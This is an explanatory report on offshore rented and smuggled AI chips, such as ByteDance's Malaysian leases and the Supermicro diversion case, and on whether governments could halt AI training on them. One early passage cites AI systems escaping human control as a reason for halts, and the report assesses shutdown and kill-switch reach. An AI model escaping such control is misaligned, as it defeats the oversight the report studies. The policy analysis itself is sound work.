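# Offshore and gray-market AI compute, and whether China or the United States could halt it

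## What a national halt has to reach

AI developers train and run their models on compute, the processing capacity of large stocks of specialised data-centre chips. Offshore compute consists of chips located outside the country whose developers use them. For example, Chinese firms rent American-designed chips in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere, and American laboratories are building data centres in the Gulf. Gray-market compute consists of chips obtained outside authorized sales channels, such as those smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. Buyers of smuggled chips have every reason to conceal them.

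Offshore and gray-market compute both bear on whether a government could stop AI development. A national halt is a government's order that AI training, AI operation or both stop across its jurisdiction. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists reasons why governments might want that ability, including AI systems that escape human control and an arms race between states. It identifies compute as the main place to intervene. Chips, unlike ideas, have a physical location, but it may be in another country. If a halt stops only the chips at home while the same developers continue abroad, rival governments have little reason to believe in it.

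The Decoder reported that Aolani Cloud has leased servers in Malaysia with Nvidia H100 chips to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, since February 2025. If a ByteDance team in Beijing were training a model on those servers, who could stop the job tonight?

The Malaysian authorities could stop a ByteDance job running on Aolani's servers if they knew which building it was in and were willing to send someone there. Aolani's engineers could lock ByteDance's account. ByteDance could end the job with a command typed in Beijing, and the Chinese government could tell it to. Nvidia could withhold its next shipment, but that would not affect the chips already installed. The US government has spent years writing rules about this kind of chip, but it would probably be the slowest to stop the job because it would have to work through one of the others.

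### Chips, training runs and the size of the target

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200 or Huawei's Ascend. Engineers wire thousands of accelerators into a cluster that can work on one task. Training means setting a model's internal numbers, called weights, by running huge amounts of data through it. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests.

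Training a model takes far more hardware than running one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common accelerators), while a cluster of only a few can run a copy. A halt on training would therefore have to reach a fairly small number of large clusters, but a halt on operation would have to reach many more sites, because anybody with the weights and a small cluster can keep running a model. Serving millions of customers still takes a large number of GPUs. Barnett would ban training above a set amount of compute, gather the larger clusters into monitored data centres and let existing models run, provided they are not themselves catastrophically dangerous. He treats shutting everything down as a last resort because it would lose the economic benefits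 of the models already in use.

A cluster is frontier-relevant if it is large and well connected enough to train a leading model, or to run one at scale. Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that training large AI systems required chips in one physical place. But developers keep publishing methods for spreading a training run over several sites, and Barnett counts these among the ways a limit on large clusters could fail.

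To compare fleets of different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, calculates it like this:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ the same figure for one H100)

Google's TPUv7 does arithmetic at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents (H100e). The unit measures only arithmetic speed, so it doesn't reflect how well the chips are connected. Ten thousand H100e in one well-networked data center can do a training run that would be difficult with the same ten thousand spread across fifty offices.

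Developers lose little by training a model far from home, because no user is waiting for a reply during training. Online games and stock trading, by contrast, work less well with every millisecond of delay between user and data centre, as Fortune (2025) explained in a report on the building boom in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore.

### Five relations between a government and a cluster

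A domestic chokepoint is a point inside a country, such as a grid connection, a data centre or a network link, at which its government can stop compute. A cluster in Johor also has chokepoints, but Malaysia controls them. Shutdown reach is a broader measure that covers both domestic and foreign clusters. It is a government's ability to stop a given cluster within a stated time, by physical, legal, corporate or technical means. People often leave out the time, but it matters because a government that can stop a cluster within months may be unable to stop it within hours.

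*人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, examines how much AI compute is on a country's territory and the nationalities of the data centres' owners and the chip vendors. A halt also depends on the company that runs the machines and the developer whose job is running on them. That makes five relations: territory, operator, user, owner and supplier. The times given for each below are rough estimates based on the steps involved.

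Control of territory is the crudest and quickest means of halting compute. The host state, the country where the data centre stands, can cut the power, block the network link or send in police without the consent of whoever owns or rents the machines. Barnett and colleagues call shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" as long as the AI is confined to data centres. It would therefore take hours if officials know the address and have the legal authority ready. Where a site has its own generators, sending in police may be faster than cutting grid power. Officials may well not know what is in the building, however. Malaysia's trade minister said only in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

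The operator holds the administrator's passwords. Heim and colleagues want governments to use operators to enforce AI rules, since operators already keep billing records, could probably tell a large training run from other work without reading the customer's data, and can restrict or cut off a customer's access. An operator can cut off access in minutes, but persuading it to do so takes longer. Its home government can claim authority under the nationality principle, which gives a state jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad.

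*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far that principle could reach. Of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, US companies operated 18%, or 48% by investment value. Chinese companies operated 8%, or 5% by value. The figures come from public reports up to the third quarter of 2024, and investment is only a stand-in for compute. For about a third of the value, the researchers could not identify an operator. The paper also warns that a claim of jurisdiction does not guarantee control, because the host state may have a competing claim and the company has to cooperate. A willing operator could act within hours, but one caught between two governments might take weeks or refuse.

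The user's government needs none of this, because the user is the developer, and an engineer in Beijing can end a job in Johor about as easily as one in the same building. The order works within hours if the company obeys. If it cheats, its government can punish managers and seize assets at home, but it cannot inspect the racks. It may not even know that the company is renting, since shell companies can hide who is behind a cloud contract (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). The order also ends only the job and leaves the chips working for the next customer.

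A company that owns AI chips may not be able to shut them down quickly. It can sell the chips, move them or let a lease run out, and its government can order it to do any of these. But it may have nobody on site, as in co-location, where a landlord supplies space, power and cooling for servers that belong to someone else. Acting through contracts and courts then takes weeks or months, unless the owner is also the operator. Tom's Hardware reports that Aolani is to be both at a much larger cluster planned for ByteDance.

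American export law helps to explain why Chinese firms rent chips in such places when they could, in principle, own them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, requires a licence for advanced chips that go to a subsidiary of a Chinese company in any country, as Crowell & Moring (2026) reported. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts that advice with the agency's new rule of November 2026.

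The supplier relation covers the companies that design the chips, write their software and ship spare parts. It gives the United States some control over every cluster of Nvidia chips in the world, but it works slowly, because refusing repairs and updates degrades a cluster over months or years. An off-switch inside the chip would act faster, but Barnett and colleagues rate such hardware mechanisms as low in technological readiness and controls at the data centre, including kill-switches, as high. Law can work a little faster than refusing support. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the November rule gives foreign data centres that already serve Chinese firms above a set size 90 days to obtain a licence. That is fast for export control but very slow for an emergency.

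When one government holds all five relations, there is little doubt that it can reach the cluster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 221 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI thinks that the chips are Huawei Ascends and that ByteDance possibly owns and uses them. If so, the building, the companies and the chip vendor are all under Chinese law. The developer may be the same one that rents a cluster in Malaysia, but shutting down that cluster would be a very different task.

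### Abroad in which sense?

"Compute abroad" can refer to three situations that call for different remedies. Chips located abroad are beyond the reach of the home government's police and grid operators, whoever owns them. Chips owned by a foreign company may be inside the country, where the government can shut them down as easily as domestically owned ones. Chips used by customers abroad are offshore compute from the customers' side. If a Chinese firm rents servers in Virginia, the US government can turn them off, but the Chinese government can only tell the firm to stop using them.

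A national halt also has to reach chips at home that the state has not recorded. The government has full authority over these chips but does not know where they are. Barnett worries about smuggling because chips without formal records may not show up in the supply-chain and financial data that investigators would normally follow. Finding them takes detective work, and a treaty with a host state does not help.

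Published totals usually answer only one of these questions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) places about three-quarters of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China, but cautions that location does not settle who uses the machines. A figure for "China's compute" by location leaves out all the racks that Chinese users rent in Johor. Counting by owner is misleading in another way, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, as Epoch AI notes in its count by user.

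### Installed chips and future chips

Export controls mostly deny a country chips that it does not yet have, whereas a halt has to stop chips that are already running. The two are easy to confuse because the same agencies and companies are involved in both, and because denial does matter a great deal over time. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate and no chip ever wore out, the total stock would also grow 2.5-fold a year, so the next twelve months of sales would add one and a half times everything installed so far. Stopping all sales for a year would then leave the world with 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had.

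That effect is large, but it would be zero on the first night of a halt, because every training run in progress would continue. Denial cannot start a halt, though it can keep one from eroding by stopping new clusters from replacing the ones a government has shut. Richardson and colleagues make a related point in favour of regulating through operators, which lets a government reach chips already in place.

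### Four hard cases

The cases below are the ones that cause most of the difficulty. Each cell names the government that holds the relation.

| Case | Territory | Owner | Operator | User | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firm renting in Johor | Malaysia | Cloud company's home state | Cloud company's home state | China | United States |
| Chinese firm renting inside the United States | United States | Usually the United States | Usually the United States | China | United States |
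| Smuggled chips in Shanghai | China, if it finds them | China, off the books | China, off the books | China | United States, with no authorized channel to the holder |
| American laboratory's cluster in Abu Dhabi | United Arab Emirates | Emirates or United States, by contract | Emirates or United States, by contract | United States | United States |

In Johor, Beijing has one of the five relations, and it can use that one quickly. A Chinese halt could therefore take effect there on the first evening if the developers complied. Beijing would need help from Malaysia or the cloud company to check whether they had.

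A US order to stop domestic data centres would also cover a Chinese firm renting compute in them. Such rentals are harder to stop through export controls. Tan wrote in May 2026 that BIS had few tools against them, because selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export.

Shanghai presents the opposite problem. The United States has the least leverage as a supplier there, because buyers of smuggled chips wouldn't turn to Nvidia for support, while China has full legal authority. Whether China could use that authority to enforce a halt depends on how many chips there are, how large the clusters are, and how easily their electricity use reveals them.

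The Stargate UAE project in Abu Dhabi is to serve OpenAI. The United States has jurisdiction over the user and the supplier, and perhaps more. It could tell OpenAI to stop immediately, which would end the company's training run. But a working cluster would remain in the UAE, available to another tenant unless the Emirates or the operator agreed to keep it shut down.

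## Chinese firms' rented chips in Southeast Asia and elsewhere

When a Chinese firm rents chips in Malaysia, one company typically builds the servers, another buys them, a third owns the building, and a subsidiary of the Chinese firm signs the contract. Few of the people involved see the whole arrangement. A government that wanted to cut off access to the chips would first have to find out whom to contact.

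### Who does what in a lease

Aivres, a Californian subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, buys Nvidia chips, builds them into servers and supplies Southeast Asia. The US government put Inspur on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in 2023 but left Aivres off it. A New York Times investigation, republished by The Indian Express as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, traced at least $5.6 billion of Aivres exports to the region between April 2024 and February 2026 through trade records. More than $3 billion of that was Nvidia equipment and computers with Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200. The buyers were data centres and technology firms that serve Alibaba, ByteDance and other large Chinese companies.

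A cloud company, which may be a specialist such as Aolani or an ordinary telephone company, buys the servers and rents them out. Indosat, an Indonesian operator, bought 32 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each from Aivres, and a Chinese startup rents them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Citing industry sources, Ho (2026) reported in *Middlemen emerge as ASEAN's No. 2 AI compute buyers* that such middlemen had become the region's second-largest buyers of AI compute by July.

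Banks lend much of the money. An analysis by the investment bank Natixis, reported in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, cites a cost model in which a B200 cluster funded mostly by debt has to be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. Such an operator would go broke if its machines sat idle for long, so it has a strong reason to resist a shutdown or look for another tenant.

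The data centre that houses the chips often belongs to another company. Natixis classifies 84% of Southeast Asia's data centres as co-location. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators. A Financial Times report, republished in Spanish as Cronicaweb's *Centros de datos respaldados por capital privado en EE. UU*, cites four unnamed people who said that such firms had backed Malaysian data centres with ByteDance as a tenant. Some of the investors did not know whether ByteDance was using the sites to access Nvidia's best chips. One executive took the view that his industry provides a building with electricity and cooling, and that the servers are none of its business. Such a landlord could cut the power very quickly but might not know which racks to disconnect.

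In the documented cases, the Chinese firm signs through a subsidiary outside China. Alibaba uses Apex Enterprise Solutions, in Singapore. Reuters has reviewed internal records of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials have investigated over suspected chip smuggling, which it denies. The entries for Apex include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

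Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system. If the systems are of the same type, Alibaba's "deposit" covered the full price, and Megaspeed legally owned machines that its customer had paid for. Alibaba would then be far more than an ordinary tenant, although the payment alone would not give it administrator access. Reuters could not tell from the records who used the computing power or whether Chinese firms used it remotely.

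### Four suitcases of hard drives

In the last steps of a lease, engineers load the data, run the job and retrieve the weights. They can do all of this over a network, but a June 2025 Wall Street Journal article, which Mint republished, describes a company that used aeroplanes instead.

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in their suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. Their employer, which the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the cluster probably had about 2,400 chips, well short of the 10,000 that Barnett gives as the low end for a frontier training run.

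Before the trip, the engineers spent more than eight weeks at home refining the data and the training program, because major changes would be hard once the data had left the country. They had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. After Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent, so a Malaysian official who looked up the tenant would have found no link to Beijing.

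The engineers also split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs, after carrying them all in one bag the year before. They flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

They took the drives by air because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. Sending 80 terabytes in two months requires about 120 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a good home connection. At that speed, 500 gigabytes of model weights would take nine hours. The finished model is much easier to move than its training data, so a government would have very little time to intercept it on its way back to China.

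A large company with a fast private line would not need the suitcases. But China could not rely on cutting network links to Malaysia to halt such work. In this case, the job would have continued because the data was already on the servers and engineers were in the building.

### Does distance prevent large training runs?

Distance matters a lot in training, but only between chips working on the same job, so being about 4,500 kilometres from Beijing does not rule out a cluster for serious training.

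During training, thousands of chips each process part of the data and then combine their results before the next step. They repeat this many thousands of times, so the connections between them have to be extremely fast. In an offshore cluster, those connections are all inside the data centre. In *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, Jacobs describes the Southeast Asian sites as having dense racks and low-latency networks comparable to those of leading American laboratories.

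The engineer's connection to the cluster carries commands, progress reports and occasional copies of the model. Light takes about 22 milliseconds to cover 4,500 kilometres of optical fibre. Real cables follow longer routes, but even a delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference to a job that runs for weeks.

Splitting one training run between Beijing and Malaysia would require sending far more data. Suppose the weights take up 500 gigabytes. In the simplest method, the two halves of the cluster would have to exchange roughly that much data after every step, which would take about nine hours at 120 megabits per second. Faster lines and methods that exchange data less often would help, but a firm that rents all its chips in one place avoids the problem and has to send the 500 gigabytes overseas only once, at the end of the run.

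So distance does not prevent large-scale training when one rented cluster holds the whole job. It still adds work, such as the eight weeks of preparation before the suitcase trip. *Analysis Report on Computing Power Center Service Providers in Southeast Asia* (2026), from the Chinese state research institute CAICT, partly attributes Johor's growth to its millisecond-level network delay to Singapore, but the short delay helps with serving customers there, not with training.

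### Why the firms went abroad

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. The Irish Times republished the article as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The report relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*. They said offshore training had risen steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

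The firms wanted Nvidia's chips both for their speed and for their mature software, which reduces the engineering work in a large training run. Chinese chips are a better substitute in inference than in training, and Jacobs reports that firms increasingly use them for inference. American law kept the best Nvidia chips out of China but, until November 2026, largely let Chinese firms rent them elsewhere. DeepSeek was the exception among the leading developers. It had reportedly built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans and trained in China.

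By restricting Nvidia chips at home, Beijing has also encouraged Chinese developers to train in places where it does not control the power supply. Chinese authorities told companies in August 2025 to stop placing new orders for Nvidia's AI processors, and regulators later barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to ByteDance staff cited by The Information. The policy loosened somewhat in January 2026, when China approved imports of more than 400,000 Nvidia H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, The Decoder reported. But the H200 is significantly less powerful than Blackwell, and Asia Times reported that the authorities had also asked large firms to consider domestic chips first.

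ByteDance also earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, runs more than a dozen AI apps and has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Its foreign customers need servers near them, so some of its compute would be abroad even if the United States dropped every export control.

### The Aolani cluster

ByteDance's best-documented large lease is with Aolani Cloud. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the arrangements, reported a plan for about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia with roughly 36,000 B200 chips. A B200 does 8-bit arithmetic a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the plan amounts to more than 80,000 H100e, which would be frontier-relevant if the chips were in one well-connected cluster.

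If the plan goes ahead, the hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Aolani told the Journal it was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware. Initial payments had reportedly been made, but Tom's Hardware noted it was unclear who was funding the expansion. Aolani said its customers do not own the chips or have any claim on them.

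No public source confirms that the cluster was completed. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* names Aolani among the recipients of Aivres shipments up to February 2026, so some hardware had arrived before the Journal's report. The best later evidence is from Aolani (2026), which announced in September that it would deploy 22,000 more GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to over 48,000.

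Subtracting the new chips leaves about 26,000, and it is unclear from the announcement whether all of those were already running. If Aolani was counting all its chips, the ByteDance cluster had not reached 36,000 by September. But 26,000 is far more chips than $100 million of hardware could have included in March, so much of the cluster may well exist.

In October, Aolani (2026) announced non-binding letters of intent for 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, on top of about 80 megawatts already committed that year.

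Aolani had begun inviting banks to join a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use in Malaysia, but the financing stalled after the United States announced its new licensing rule on 16 November. Bankers at five lenders discussed pulling out or staying out, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance*. Some bankers privately described the loan as dead. Aolani said on the record that it was working with regulators and lenders to deliver the project in compliance with the rule.

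The $480 million loan would pay for roughly 7,000 chips at about $69,000 each, the price implied by the March report. It could therefore fund either the unfinished part of the original cluster or a later addition. Aolani may need a new server supplier, because Nvidia told Reuters it did not plan to sell to Aivres.

Most likely, ByteDance has part of the cluster and cannot get the rest for now. As of 1 December 2026, there were no reports that ByteDance had lost the chips it already rented from Aolani.

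### Alibaba, Oracle and the other sites

There is stronger evidence that Alibaba paid for offshore compute than that it used it. AsiaOne reports that Apex paid Megaspeed and other suppliers about $4.2 billion up front for compute in Southeast Asia. The Megaspeed records also cover projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The US government blacklisted both Apex and Megaspeed on 23 November over concerns about possible diversion. Alibaba disputes the listing and says it never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

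The evidence that Alibaba trains its best models in the region comes mainly from the Financial Times' unnamed sources. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, says only that Alibaba and ByteDance "seem to have primarily relied on" Nvidia chips there for their most advanced models. None of this evidence links a specific Alibaba model to a specific building.

ByteDance's arrangement with Oracle, the American cloud company, may be much larger than the one with Aolani. The research firm SemiAnalysis considers ByteDance Oracle's largest customer. A rough outside projection for summer 2026 put their largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, at perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents. The B300 is a later Blackwell chip with about the same 8-bit speed as the B200, so the cluster would have roughly seven times the capacity of the Aolani plan. The projection may have been wrong about the size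 or the date.

If it is even half right, Oracle, an American company, operates the largest block of ByteDance's rented compute in the region. Washington could give Oracle an order directly, which it cannot do with Aolani. Beijing could tell ByteDance to stop renting from either company.

ByteDance has also rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle inside the United States, according to two unnamed people cited by The Information. Other unnamed sources told the publication that China Telecom had sought a similar deal with other cloud providers, and that Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about chips for data centres they would run themselves in the United States. These talks may not have led to deals, and much less is known about this route than about renting in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies most likely prefer third countries because American agencies can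 gather intelligence more easily inside the United States.

The evidence is even thinner for Japan and Finland. Natixis mentions Japanese deals "under review" and says that ByteDance's data centres in Finland may fall under the new US rule, but it gives no chip numbers for either country. DayOne, a Singapore company whose largest tenant is reportedly ByteDance, operates in Finland, according to The Business Times' *DayOne's Johor data centre project gets RM15 billion boost in financing*. But a ByteDance data centre in Finland could hold only ordinary servers for TikTok videos.

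### What the Natixis figure counts

Natixis estimated in November 2026 that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. The share ranges from around 15% in Singapore to more than 45% in Malaysia and Thailand.

The 32% estimate is China's share of all the region's data-centre capacity, not just its AI chips. The industry usually measures this capacity in megawatts, and a megawatt used to store shopping records counts as much as one used to train a language model. The total is also uncertain, since the property firm Jones Lang LaSalle put the four countries at nearly 2,000 megawatts in mid-2025, whereas CAICT's figures for the same year add up to about 4,000. China's 32% could therefore be about 640 megawatts or nearly 1,300, and neither figure separates out the power used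 by accelerators.

The label "China-linked" also covers both data centres that Chinese firms own and those where they are only tenants. Bridge Data Centres belongs to Bain Capital, an American private equity firm, and Natixis links it to China mainly because ByteDance is reportedly its largest tenant. The distinction matters for a national halt because Beijing can give orders to ByteDance but has no authority over Bain.

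According to Natixis, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates compute rented overseas at 23% of China's total in 2026. Natixis adds that Southeast Asia hosts about two-thirds of the rental demand.

### The rush and the freeze of November 2026

In early November a scandal broke over links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed. Chinese AI companies feared that it would push Washington to restrict remote access, and some tried to reserve capacity abroad before that happened. Three unnamed people described the rush to Reuters, whose report The Business Times published as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to reserve overseas chips, other companies had contacted data-centre operators, and smaller laboratories were considering similar steps. The report gives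 no figure for the capacity secured.

Reserving existing chips can change who uses them without adding to the supply. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the arrangement, reported that in early 2025 a Beijing technology firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company. A rush of such deals could raise the Chinese share of a region's compute within weeks.

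The new US rule came on 16 November, and lenders delayed or reconsidered several large deals, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*. These included a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge and a $372 million loan for Digital Halo, whose planned Malaysian data centre would serve Alibaba and others. According to a single unnamed industry insider in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other partners that it was temporarily suspending server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

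Frozen loans and suspended shipments affect chips that have not yet arrived. Because of the 90-day licensing window, data centres already serving Chinese firms did not have to switch anything off that month.

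## Smuggled accelerators inside China

Chinese companies that cannot or would rather not rent Nvidia's best chips abroad can buy smuggled ones in China. Beijing has full authority over these chips, so how much they would weaken a Chinese halt depends on how many there are and how well their owners have hidden them from the government.

Smuggling usually takes two steps, diversion and resale. Diversion redirects chips from their declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one. A company in a country that may receive the chips orders them, and they travel on to China under paperwork that conceals the move. Brokers and shops in China then sell them to users. Sometimes the user has arranged everything through a shell company, and the "sale" only moves the chips between its own firms.

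Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told lawmakers that smuggling was a fact, Quartz reported, and the court cases since then mostly support him. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, by contrast, used to say there was no evidence of diversion and that server systems weighing nearly two tons were easy to track.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that, at their direction, a Southeast Asian firm identified only as Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025. According to prosecutors, false records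 made Company-1 look like the end user, and inspectors were to be shown thousands of non-working replicas because the real servers had already left for China.

The $2.5 billion covers everything Company-1 bought, and China may have received less. The Justice Department expressly says that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China, all in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. The total that reached China is probably much higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes prosecutors' allegation that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. That would put China's share above $1.25 billion.

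Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea confirms that a scheme existed but does not establish how many servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Chang has not appeared in court.

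The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). The company is not a defendant, and an investigation led by its board found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. Gerut adds that an internal review in 2024 examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although the scheme was already running by then if prosecutors are right about the dates.

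Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and named Alibaba among the end customers. Alibaba denies any business ties with OBON or Supermicro and says its data centres have never used banned Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. If Bloomberg is right, some of the largest known batch of smuggled chips went to one of China's best-known companies, whose data centres Beijing could easily find.

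### Megaspeed's missing chips

The evidence against Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that took Alibaba's large deposits, is that it reportedly imported more Nvidia GPUs than Nvidia counted at its sites. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000.

That leaves about 50,000 chips with no known location. They may be in China, but they could also have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not catalogued. Epoch AI considers it possible that anywhere from none to all of them reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found that the company has an opaque ownership structure and owners who may have ties to China, but its findings do not show where the chips are.

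In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, who formerly controlled Megaspeed. Business Standard's *Gigabyte traces Nvidia AI servers found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, matched the serial numbers to a shipment it sent to Malaysia in late 2025. Megaspeed says that Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, left the company in August 2025. *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*, from the minor news site NewsBricks, reports that the Malaysian customer was neither Megaspeed nor one of the firms that Washington blacklisted with it. The find therefore doesn't explain Megaspeed's missing chips, but it shows that a Blackwell rack can reach Shanghai through Malaysia.

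### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI added up every case of diverted or missing chips it could find from 2024 and 2025, and got a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total: Supermicro, with about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000. Both figures are the largest the cases allow, since they assume that all $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers and all 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips are in China. If you count only $510 million of the Supermicro servers, assume the same mix of chips, and leave out Megaspeed, the total falls to about 60,000 H100e.

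The headline value of a smuggling case can be misleading. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan, and his company Hao Global admitted to smuggling Nvidia chips worth $160 million, in what prosecutors called the first conviction for AI diversion. But KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported that the authorities had stopped about $100 million more from leaving. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China. At $25,000 each, the price its figures imply for H100s in other cases, those chips would be worth about $44 million.

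Epoch AI therefore discounts the list for false or overstated allegations and for chips that never arrived. It then scales the result up for smuggling that nobody has detected:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The last term matters most, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI's median guess is that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of the smuggling, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades, such as drugs, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This reasoning is sensible but too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 15% from one of 50%.

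This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e through 2025. Working backwards at a detection rate of 25%, the discounted list must come to roughly 130,000 H100e. Holding that fixed shows how far the answer moves:

| Share of smuggling detected | Smuggled through 2025 (H100e, rough) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 50% | 265,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 |

At 25%, undetected smugglers would have moved about 400,000 H100e. That would take nearly three more operations of the full size alleged in the Supermicro case, or many small ones. That is a lot to have missed, but not absurd. The authorities had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the case became public, and other investigations may be under way.

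### The view from the Chinese market

Epoch AI's second estimate starts from the sellers inside China. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000. The Financial Times later reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips had entered China during the few months of 2025 when Washington blocked the H20, almost $400 million of them through one seller.

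The model multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each normally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. It then adds an allowance for chips that bypass this market, assuming about 82% pass through sellers whom reporters could find. The result is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The largest sellers in the model move almost sixty times as many chips as the smallest, so the total depends heavily on how many large sellers there are. Sellers may also buy from each other, in which case the multiplication counts some chips twice.

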